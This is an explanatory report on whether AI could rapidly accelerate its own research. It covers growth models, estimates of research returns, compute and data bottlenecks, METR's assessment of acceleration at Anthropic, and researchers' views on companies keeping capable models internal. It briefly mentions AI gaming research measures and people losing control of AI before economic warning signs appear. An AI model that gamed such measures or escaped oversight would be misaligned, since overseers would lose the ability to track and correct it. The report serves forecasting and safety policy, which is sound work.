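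The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, adds that AI research is unusually easy to check. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it did not see in training, which is what the first stage of training aims to improve. Discoveries also tend to carry over to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and it later proved good at generating images. Patel expects that AI systems especially good at AI research could make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.

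Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objects that most of the work lies in defining a measure that an AI cannot game and finding the data to go with it. Patel answers with a study he did with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. They compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better model designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and at generating artificial text, which takes no expertise outside machine learning. This is fairly good evidence that an AI company could do such work without help from the rest of the economy, but weaker evidence that AI could do all of it, since somebody still has to decide which lines of research are worth pursuing.

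Kapoor and colleagues take automated AI research seriously and have begun to test for it. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents, and they plan to repeat the tests with newer models. If reviewers began to accept such papers regularly, the chasm would no longer be a good reason to expect slow progress. The broader claim about society would be in doubt if ministries and hospitals reorganised around AI within months, or if an AI system that almost nobody had adopted caused great harm.

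### Warning from weaker systems

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the real thing, so somebody will build it first. A slightly worse version of an extremely intelligent AI would already transform the world, producing economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the real thing would, so nobody could have missed what was happening by the time the strongest systems arrived. This argument does not rely on progress staying slow.

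A gradual path, or "slow takeoff", usually means that world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year. World output grows about 3% a year today and has never grown as fast as 19%.

Human evolution seems to be a counterexample to gradual progress, because human brains differ only modestly from those of chimpanzees, which have no science. Christiano thinks the comparison is weak because natural selection never favoured chimpanzees that were good at science, whereas developers try to make every AI system as useful as they can. Yudkowsky was not persuaded. In their published exchange, he expected world economic growth to stay near 5% a year until a sudden catastrophe.

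AI's record since 2018 mostly favours Christiano, since weaker systems did come first and hundreds of millions of people found them useful. However, the economy may be a poor place to look for the warning. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes this point by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Suppose the AI part starts at 1% of output and grows fourfold every year, while the rest grows by 3%:

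| Year | AI part | Everything else | Growth in total output over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | |
| 1 | 4 | 102 | 6% |
| 2 | 16 | 105 | 14% |
| 3 | 64 | 108 | 42% |
| 4 | 256 | 111 | 113% |

AI's part of output never jumps, but total output more than doubles in the fourth year without a four-year doubling first. A government that waited for growth above 10% would get its signal at the end of year 2, and output would triple over the next two years. People could also lose control of AI before growth picked up, because losing control depends on what the systems can do rather than on how much anyone pays for them.

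AI companies may give an earlier signal. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson expected AI to automate AI research before the wider economy. He gave a 25% chance that AI would go from being able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to all of them in less than a year, and only a 10% chance that the same step would happen that fast within AI research. These are older guesses, but they suggest that someone watching AI research would get more notice than someone watching the economy. Anthropic's figure of 26% for August 2026 does not measure quite what Davidson meant by 20%, but the transition he described may already have begun there.

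Patel's description of GPT-6 also suggests that AI could excel at research while it is still of limited use in most jobs. He says it can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are famous problems in mathematics, but can't be his video editor. If that happened with AI research, weaker systems would still have come before stronger ones, as Christiano expected, but most of the early signs would be inside a few companies. The clearest evidence against Christiano's view would be a system that could do nearly all AI research when its predecessors had been of little help.

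A visible warning would still have to come early enough for a legislature to act on it. The 13-month law would fit easily into a four-year doubling of output if lawmakers began in the first year, but if they waited until output was doubling every year, the economy would more than double before the law took effect.

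## Whether AI can keep speeding up its own research

Whether progress keeps accelerating once AI helps with AI research depends on two opposing effects. Better AI adds research labour, but the easy discoveries run out, so each improvement needs more labour than the last. Economists use equations to model both effects in ordinary research. If AI does all its own research, the result of these equations depends on a single number, r. Researchers have only rough estimates of r, and the equations leave out several things that could hold AI research back.

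### When growth speeds itself up

Let A stand for an AI system's efficiency, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of compute, and let dA/dt stand for the speed at which A rises. The simplest equation for a feedback loop makes that speed depend on A itself:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here k is a constant and A^p means A raised to the power p. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^(p−1), which is the proportion by which A grows in a year. The power p decides how A behaves:

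- If p is 0, A rises by the same amount every year.
- If p lies between 0 and 1, A gains more each year than the year before, but its growth rate falls.
- If p is exactly 1, the growth rate stays the same, as with savings at a fixed rate of interest. This is exponential growth.
- If p is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The doubling times shrink so quickly that they add up to a finite total, and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. Mathematicians call this a singularity, or a vertical asymptote.

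Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. People who use such equations mostly expect them to fit well for a while and then fail.

To find p for AI research, modellers borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces new ideas:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ its productivity. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers helps. With λ = 0.6, doubling the staff makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.4 and a staff of fixed size, each doubling of A cuts its growth rate by about a quarter.

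As long as people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. But AI labour is compute times efficiency, so L = CA. If AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed, the equation becomes:

dA/dt = δ × (CA)^λ × A^(1−β) = δC^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

This is the first equation again, with p = 1 + λ − β. The power p is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, or equivalently when r = λ/β is larger than 1. Here r is the returns to research effort, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

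With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5. Each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 15%, so the next doubling takes 87% as long. Even an unlimited number of doublings would take only about 7.7 times as long as the first one, including 6.7 times for those after the first. The table compares this case with two others, assuming that the first doubling always takes six months.

| λ | β | r | 1st doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | First ten together |
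|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 6 months | 10 months | 21 months | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 6 months | 3.4 months | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |

Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as efficient. If r is 0.67, they take only ten years, even though progress slows throughout. If r is 1.5, they take 35 months, and the first five take 23 of those, so most of the time to react comes while progress still looks fairly ordinary.

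### Every loop takes time

These equations treat improvement as continuous, as if every small gain in efficiency went straight back into research. But a company has to develop, train and test a new system before using it. In August 2026, Ord calculated how much this delay changes the mathematics and found that the generation time, here the length of one round of improvement, is as decisive as it was in Fermi's pile.

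A microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker forms such a loop. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to return, and the volume rises in steps of that length. People hardly notice steps so short, but the steps in AI research can last months. If every loop takes three months, only four fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so A stays finite at every date, even if every loop squares it.

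Ord's theorem gives the exact conditions for a singularity when improvement comes in steps. A reaches infinity in a finite time if and only if both of these hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many loops fit into a limited period.
2. The gains from the loops add up to infinity.

Loops of half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on all fit into a single year. Loops of one year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on also shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their total grows without limit, and there is no singularity however large the gains. If the times shrink fast enough, very small gains are enough for a singularity, even if they diminish from loop to loop. The hardware model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 meets both conditions, because each generation of computers takes half as long as the one before.

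Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity on any date. Ord's example is dA/dt = A log(A). This would describe the number of AI researchers, A, if each one got slightly more done in a larger community, in proportion to the logarithm of its size. The growth rate would then keep rising, but A would always stay finite. In continuous equations, such cases occupy a very narrow band between p = 1 and any larger p. With loops of fixed length, they are the normal result whenever gains rise more than proportionally with A.

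Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He considers it plausible that an explosion would go through four phases, which he numbers from 0:

- In phase 0, people do the research and A grows exponentially.
- In phase 1, AI takes over more of the work and the loops get shorter, so the growth rate climbs.
- In phase 2, the loops can't get any shorter. A grows exponentially again, at a much higher rate.
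- In phase 3, A approaches some upper limit and levels off.

For example, suppose that each loop doubles A. The first loop takes six months, and each later one takes 13% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of three months. The loops reach that minimum after five loops. From then on, A grows sixteenfold a year, compared with fourfold at the start, until it nears its limit.

Governments would have reason to worry even without a singularity. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. His theorem also makes warnings harder to interpret, because whether the sums are finite depends on all future loops. No measurement over a limited period can therefore prove or rule out that growth is heading for a singularity. He suggests that companies could at least report their generation times.

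### What researchers know about r

The best-known estimates come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They looked at computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and reward). They used the number of papers published in each field as a proxy for research effort, and compared its growth with the growth in software efficiency. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9.

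Estimates of r are very uncertain. For language models the 90% interval runs from 1.07 to 3.21, but for computer vision it starts at 0.73 and for reinforcement learning at 0.38. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists a separate estimate of 0.83 from computer chess. Ho and Whitfill also tried a different measure of effort, based on OpenAI's staff and compute spending since late 2022, and the growth rates they use for it give an r of about 0.96.

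The number of papers is a poor measure of research effort. For example, language models rely on residual connections, a technique that owes much to computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the work behind them. Ho and Whitfill think including academic research might raise r, because academic effort has probably grown more slowly than effort at AI companies. They also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

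Chan and colleagues used these estimates to calculate how quickly research would accelerate once AI had fully automated it. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months. By then, what takes a year at today's pace would take five weeks. The calculation assumes that r stays at this level and that nothing else slows progress.

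A λ of 1.40, however, means that doubling the number of researchers working at once more than doubles their progress, which the usual model does not allow. The speed of the acceleration depends on the gap between λ and β, while r is only their ratio. With r unchanged, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months if λ were 1 and about three years if λ were 0.6. For a law that takes 13 months to come into force, this difference could matter more than whether r is 1.2 or 1.9.

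An r only slightly above 1 might never produce an explosion in practice, because AI would run out of room to improve. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) after full automation before it hit effective limits. With the figures Chan and colleagues use, a tenfold speed-up needs efficiency to rise about 370-fold, which is less than three orders of magnitude. With r at 1.07 and λ at 0.6, the same speed-up would need more than 25 orders of magnitude. Nobody has measured how much room there is, but if Forethought's range is about right, efficiency would hit its limits before an r of 1.07 produced a tenfold speed-up.

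### Compute for experiments

AI researchers can think of new methods, but testing them takes chips. If labour can substitute for compute, a larger workforce can make up for a shortage of compute by designing better experiments. If the two are complements, meaning each is of little use without the other, the extra researchers will mostly be waiting for chips to run their experiments on.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out whether compute can substitute for labour in AI research, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Wages rose sharply over that period relative to the price of compute. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee. The elasticity of substitution measures this response as the percentage by which compute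 per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. If it is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and the test for an explosion remains whether r exceeds 1. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits what any number of researchers can achieve. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as AI improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

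Their first model gives an elasticity of 2.58, so labour could replace compute quite easily. In the second, they count how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. Each such experiment needs more compute every year because those models keep growing. This model gives an elasticity of −0.10. In theory an elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is not statistically different from zero. Taken literally, an elasticity of zero means that extra labour achieves nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

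Whitfill and Wu do not know which model is right, and their data are weak, with only 27 observations, one per company and year. They had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10%. An error in the assumed ratio matters little if the true ratio stayed constant, but if the true ratio changed over the years, the second result could be badly wrong.

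Ho and Whitfill consider a case in between, in which more labour always helps but helps less when compute stays fixed. Companies spend roughly two thirds of their research money on compute, so in this case only a third of r counts towards the loop. That reduces even an r of 1.9 to about 0.6.

A compute bottleneck might also stop the acceleration only after progress had become very fast. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a standard economic formula in which compute and labour are complements, though not extreme ones. Under this formula, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress by at most about 30-fold. At that speed, a year of today's progress would take about 12 days.

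Researchers disagree about whether AI could get around the bottleneck. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* points out that better algorithms have reduced the compute that experiments need. Whitfill and Wu reply in effect that the same algorithms also make the largest training runs more powerful, so a company can still run only the same number of full-size experiments. It would help more if researchers could predict from small experiments what will work at full size, and Chan and colleagues note that some predictions from very small experiments already succeed. But Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) found that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

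Tadepalli describes a study that retrained old designs with and without particular innovations. It accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and all but about 2.6-fold of this depended on training at larger scale. If algorithmic progress inherently depends on scale, fixing the stock of chips would stop most of it, and estimates of r from those years are too high. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that researchers looked for methods that suit large training runs because they expected to have more compute every year. With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for methods that suit small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

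An experiment could help decide between these views. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much software progress they make. If researchers with little compute made nearly as much progress as the others, the case that compute is a serious bottleneck would be much weaker.

### Data

AI progress depends on training examples as well as better algorithms. According to Chan and colleagues, internet data is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems more capable than they are.

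Companies have partly replaced such data with problems whose answers a computer can check. This works well for AI research, but in biology an AI agent may have to wait for a slow and expensive laboratory test.

In Patel and Han's study, better data explained more of the progress than better model designs did, which Patel takes as a good sign for automation. Ho and Whitfill say a similar finding could make them think an intelligence explosion less likely. Much depends on the kind of data improvement. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering the text used in the first stage of training gives only a one-time boost, while AI could keep building new practice problems for the later stages.

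Even if limited data does not stop AI from speeding up its own research, it could confine the speedup to certain kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI quickly gets better at improving algorithms, and perhaps at mathematics and programming, but hardly improves at work that nobody can check quickly. This might have little visible effect on the economy. The acceleration might not stay narrow, because a system that is very good at improving algorithms could discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help it in other fields too.

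### Tasks that AI cannot do

The derivation of r assumes that AI does all the research. If people still have to do some of it, their part can slow down the rest. Suppose people do 10% of the work, and every project needs all its tasks in fixed proportions. Even if AI did its 90% instantly and for free, research would be at most ten times as fast.

AI might take over the remaining tasks quickly enough to keep pushing this limit back. Chan and colleagues report that a July 2026 paper by Davidson and three co-authors found this possible in principle. In the paper's joint model of software and hardware research, automating both fast enough could set off an intelligence explosion despite the tasks that remained. Chan and colleagues add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they will matter.

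Tadepalli examines software alone. He objects to the standard model because it implies that enough weak researchers are equal to one very good researcher. On that model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

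In his model, an explosion requires both the efficiency and the capability of AI to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster, but the research is still held up until people finish theirs. Improving only capability lets AI do more kinds of work, but a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover them all.

Tadepalli estimates AI capability using METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He estimates from the lengths of 96 METR test tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that people still do. If people did 10% of the research, one doubling would leave them with 4% and the next with 1.6%. However, the lengths of these tasks may be a poor guide to the work inside an AI company.

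Capability passes his test, with returns of 3.45, well above the required 1. Efficiency scores 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When he ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of the runs. He says this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect scattered and often poor evidence. The finding that efficiency is more likely than capability to hold AI back is more robust, since it appeared in 80% of the runs. The model omits experimental compute, the complete automation of research, and an explosion driven by AI with better judgement than any person about which research to pursue.

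The loop could also stall because AI is good at improving only part of the process. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting temporary speedup a growth spurt. If training consists of two equally expensive steps and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by about half and then stops falling. Someone who measured progress during the spurt could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion.

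In a METR experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People could keep finding improvements for longer, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The evidence is limited because the agents' progress curve comes from a single run. If the pattern holds more generally, running twice as many copies of today's AI provides much less than twice the research labour, and the simple equation overstates the feedback.

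### Training runs that take months

Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow an intelligence explosion. Their calculation suggests the effect could be large. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the third takes less than three months, and the ninth takes about two weeks. If every doubling needed a new three-month training run, progress could never be more than 1.5 times as fast as today.

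One training run can include several improvements. But if progress were ten times as fast as today and each run took three months, each new model would have to be about 100 times as efficient as the one before. Researchers would also have to find all those improvements without testing them in a full-sized model along the way.

Companies can shorten the loop by improving a model after its main training, or by giving it better tools, without starting again. They can also use gains in training efficiency to reach the same capability in a shorter run, and Forethought argues that repeated gains of this kind could let progress keep accelerating. But a company that shortens its runs gives up some of the capability that a full-length run would have given. Ord expects the quickest loops to run out of gains soon if nothing else changes. For example, an agent can redesign the software around itself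 in seconds, but the gains are limited if the model inside stays the same.

### How strong the loop is now

Most of these estimates describe a future in which AI does all or nearly all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's feedback loop between AI and AI research is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration without more people or chips. For that to happen, the product of three effects must be greater than 1: how much algorithms improve with extra research effort, how much AI improves with better algorithms, and how much research effort increases with better AI.

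They set the first factor at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the second, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For an acceleration to continue, those 4.5 points must roughly double research productivity, a gain of about 15% per point.

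The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Staff who answered a more recent Anthropic survey said AI made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very probably overestimated the effect. If the true gain was twofold, the figure would be about 4%.

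On these numbers, the loop would have to be about 1.7 to 3.5 times as strong to sustain itself, a smaller gap than Naam's estimate of 5 to 10 times. The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and research inputs still triple, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and the survey's 9% would already exceed it. But research inputs may also have grown faster, which would push the threshold back up.

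They expect the effect of each additional point to keep growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues, who draw on their work, conclude that AI has not yet reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably getting close. Even after AI reaches it, an acceleration that only just sustains itself could take years to become an explosion.

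The companies have much of the information that would narrow these estimates, especially how they divide their research spending among staff, experiments and running AI agents. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but it did not say what the share was.

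## What has been measured inside AI companies and who would notice a start

Outsiders usually judge the pace of AI research from released models and what companies choose to publish. In the second half of 2026, METR got a much closer look at one company, Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far on whether AI already speeds up its own development, although Anthropic removed most of what the evaluators had found most informative.

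### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Chan and Huamani (2026) of the Associated Press add in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and that Anthropic invited it in while preparing to sell shares to the public. Salvaggio's worry about the timing is fair, but METR had no fee at stake.

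The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It includes models the company never released. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that these models are dated from the day most employees could start using them, which puts them on the same timeline as the public ones. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

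Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave METR estimates from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, and it offers two explanations for why this is lower than its estimate for Anthropic alone. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case including the competitors distorts the comparison. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

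Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, with the model Claude Mythos, without a lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain. Including them also raised the estimate to 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The evaluators were therefore probably not looking for a doubling.

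These findings all concern well-specified tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that nobody knows how well they carry over to more complex work. If Kapoor and his co-authors are right about a growing gap between the two kinds of task, a doubling on well-specified tasks could come with very little gain on complex ones.

The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size. Lorica reports that the evaluators are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. They guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. AI contributes mostly by helping human researchers. According to Globaia's summary of the finding, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though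 Anthropic's researchers describe "signs of life".

Epoch AI, which runs the original index, found that progress across the industry had already sped up by 90% in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with greater use of reinforcement learning. Because a new method can also nearly double the pace, the 80% figure is needed to distinguish the events of 2026 from a repeat of 2024.

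Readers have to take that figure largely on trust. METR could share its highest-level conclusions and say where they relied on removed evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who saw everything might still disagree with the evaluators. Readers also have to largely trust the evaluators' finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks too.

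### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

A day after METR published, one of its staff argued that the result was a much bigger deal than it sounded. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. She reasons backwards from the doubled pace to how much faster the researchers must be working:

1. Capability grows through more training compute and through better software. If only the software part has sped up, it must have more than doubled to double the total. She puts it at 2.5 to 3 times, and widens this to 2 to 3 times because of the uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it.
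2. Better software takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour. Progress 2 to 3 times as fast then needs 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. To keep up the new pace for several months, the labour has to go on growing, perhaps to about 10 times the old level.

In Cotra's picture, every researcher gets ten days for each day that passes outside. Each would produce more than a team of ten, since teams waste much of their effort on coordination and duplicated work.

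The arithmetic in the first step is correct. If compute and software used to contribute equally, doubling the overall rate of progress through software alone requires software progress to be three times as fast. If software used to contribute two thirds, it must be 2.5 times as fast. But squaring the answer also magnifies every error in it. The table is based on four of METR's estimates, with 80% of each gain attributed to AI and equal contributions from compute and software throughout.

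| Overall pace | Pace with AI's part alone | Software progress needed | Research labour needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.08 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.32 times | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.72 times | 2.4 times | 6 times |
| 2.9 times | 2.52 times | 4 times | 16 times |

METR's range of results is therefore consistent with anything from a modest boost to something well beyond Cotra's figure. The weight given to labour matters nearly as much. The 6 in the third row becomes about 14 if labour counts for a third, roughly its share of research spending, and falls below 4 if labour counts for two thirds.

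The allowance for used-up discoveries seems about right. Suppose software efficiency normally triples in a year and β, the exponent for ideas getting harder to find, is 0.4. Six months at 2.4 times the normal speed would then raise the labour needed from 6 times to about 11. Tenfold is a sensible central guess, given METR's main estimate and equal weights, but the range around it is very wide.

In the dispute about compute for experiments, the most extreme position is that extra labour achieves nothing without more large experiments. That can't be true at present if METR is right that AI labour caused most of the acceleration, unless Anthropic also moved a lot of compute into experiments from elsewhere. The material Anthropic removed probably includes the evidence that would settle this.

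Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, though that condition is doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop sustains itself once each point on the capabilities index adds about 15% to research productivity. A tenfold gain over the 16 points they compared, rather than the fourfold gain in the staff survey, would work out to about 15% a point, right at the threshold. But Anthropic's staff now use stronger models than the ones in that comparison, so the tenfold gain is spread over more points, and each point adds less. Even on Cotra's figure, the loop may only just sustain itself, which would not produce superintelligence in a year.

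Other forecasters extrapolate from different data. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, favour coding uplift, the speedup that AI gives to software engineers at the leading companies. They estimate how long the excess of this uplift above 1 takes to double. An engineer who works three times as fast has an excess of 2, so two more doublings would raise the excess to 8 and make the engineer nine times as fast. They extend the trend to the point where a company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August their timelines had shortened only slightly. Mowshowitz cites Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures for autonomous research work and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

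Todd's curve extrapolates from a share of the work that rose from 1% to 26% in five months. That growth has to slow as the share nears 100%, and people will probably still be doing the hardest tasks at that point. Still, the extrapolation shows how little time there might be if it held, which is a reason to get better data quickly.

### Code counts, surveys and trials

The companies' own figures are a better measure of how much work AI does than of how much that work is worth. The 26% counts research and development that AI finished with only high-level supervision, and a company could reach that share by handing over its most routine tasks. The figure of more than 80% for AI-written code has the same weakness. Chan and colleagues give a better idea of how difficult the work is. They report that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, up from seconds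 in 2023, and that some tentative extrapolations put months-long projects within reach by mid-2028.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used the amount of code merged at Anthropic to estimate how much coding agents had raised researchers' productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, people there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. But every standard economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumed that code was still as good and as concise, line for line, as it was before 2025. If AI takes twice as many lines to do the same thing, the useful increase in code is fourfold. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

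People are bad at judging how much AI helps them, so asking staff is simpler but unreliable. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI had made them three times as fast at the median, but had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. The two can differ because people may work faster on tasks that matter little. Respondents estimated the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from the newest internal models, and finds this surprisingly close to her own tenfold estimate, but the match should count for little given how unreliable such reports are.

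Companies have used surveys as safety evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, it objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the models of the time posed very low risk, but based this mainly on other evidence. It asked for leading indicators, which change before the acceleration is well under way.

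Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* makes a similar complaint. It asks Anthropic to state how large senior people such as its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, think the speedup is, and to drop the survey from its published model reports if the company thinks the answers mean little. Ideally, an outside party would question the staff.

Controlled trials avoid the problem of self-assessment by letting developers use AI on some tasks but not others and comparing the results. But as AI gets better, fewer developers want to work without it. In a February update on its trials, METR (2026) reported that it was missing the tasks on which people expected AI to help most, and probably the heaviest users too, so its estimate of how much AI helped was likely a lower bound. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have kept some developers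 away.

Surveys therefore probably overestimate the figure, and trials probably underestimate it. The assessment of Anthropic avoids both errors by measuring how fast the models improved. But an index of finished models shows an acceleration only after the research behind it is done.

### Research behind closed doors

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, a year before METR's visit. The interviews covered how the researchers thought automated research would arrive and whether anyone outside would see it. The team invited 182 people, and each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Eleven of those interviewed worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry and from nonprofits. Field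 alone identified the recurring themes, and Claude sorted the answers into categories for the charts.

Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They largely agreed that AI would progress from coding assistants to systems that run whole projects, but disagreed about what comes after. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews, but only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself.

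The sample can't show what the field as a whole believes, because six out of seven people declined and the team found some of the participants through papers and workshops on self-improving AI. Company researchers could differ from university researchers because they see the newest systems. But the split may also arise because people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join AI companies, and because those companies want to impress investors.

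The answers about secrecy are more useful, because the people who gave them know how companies decide what to release. Of the 20 who answered clearly, ten expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers. The reasons given for secrecy were that a released model would help competitors (12 interviews) and that compute used to serve customers isn't available for research (ten interviews). The main argument for public release was that companies have to show investors growing revenue. One participant thought companies might sell weaker versions and keep the best for themselves.

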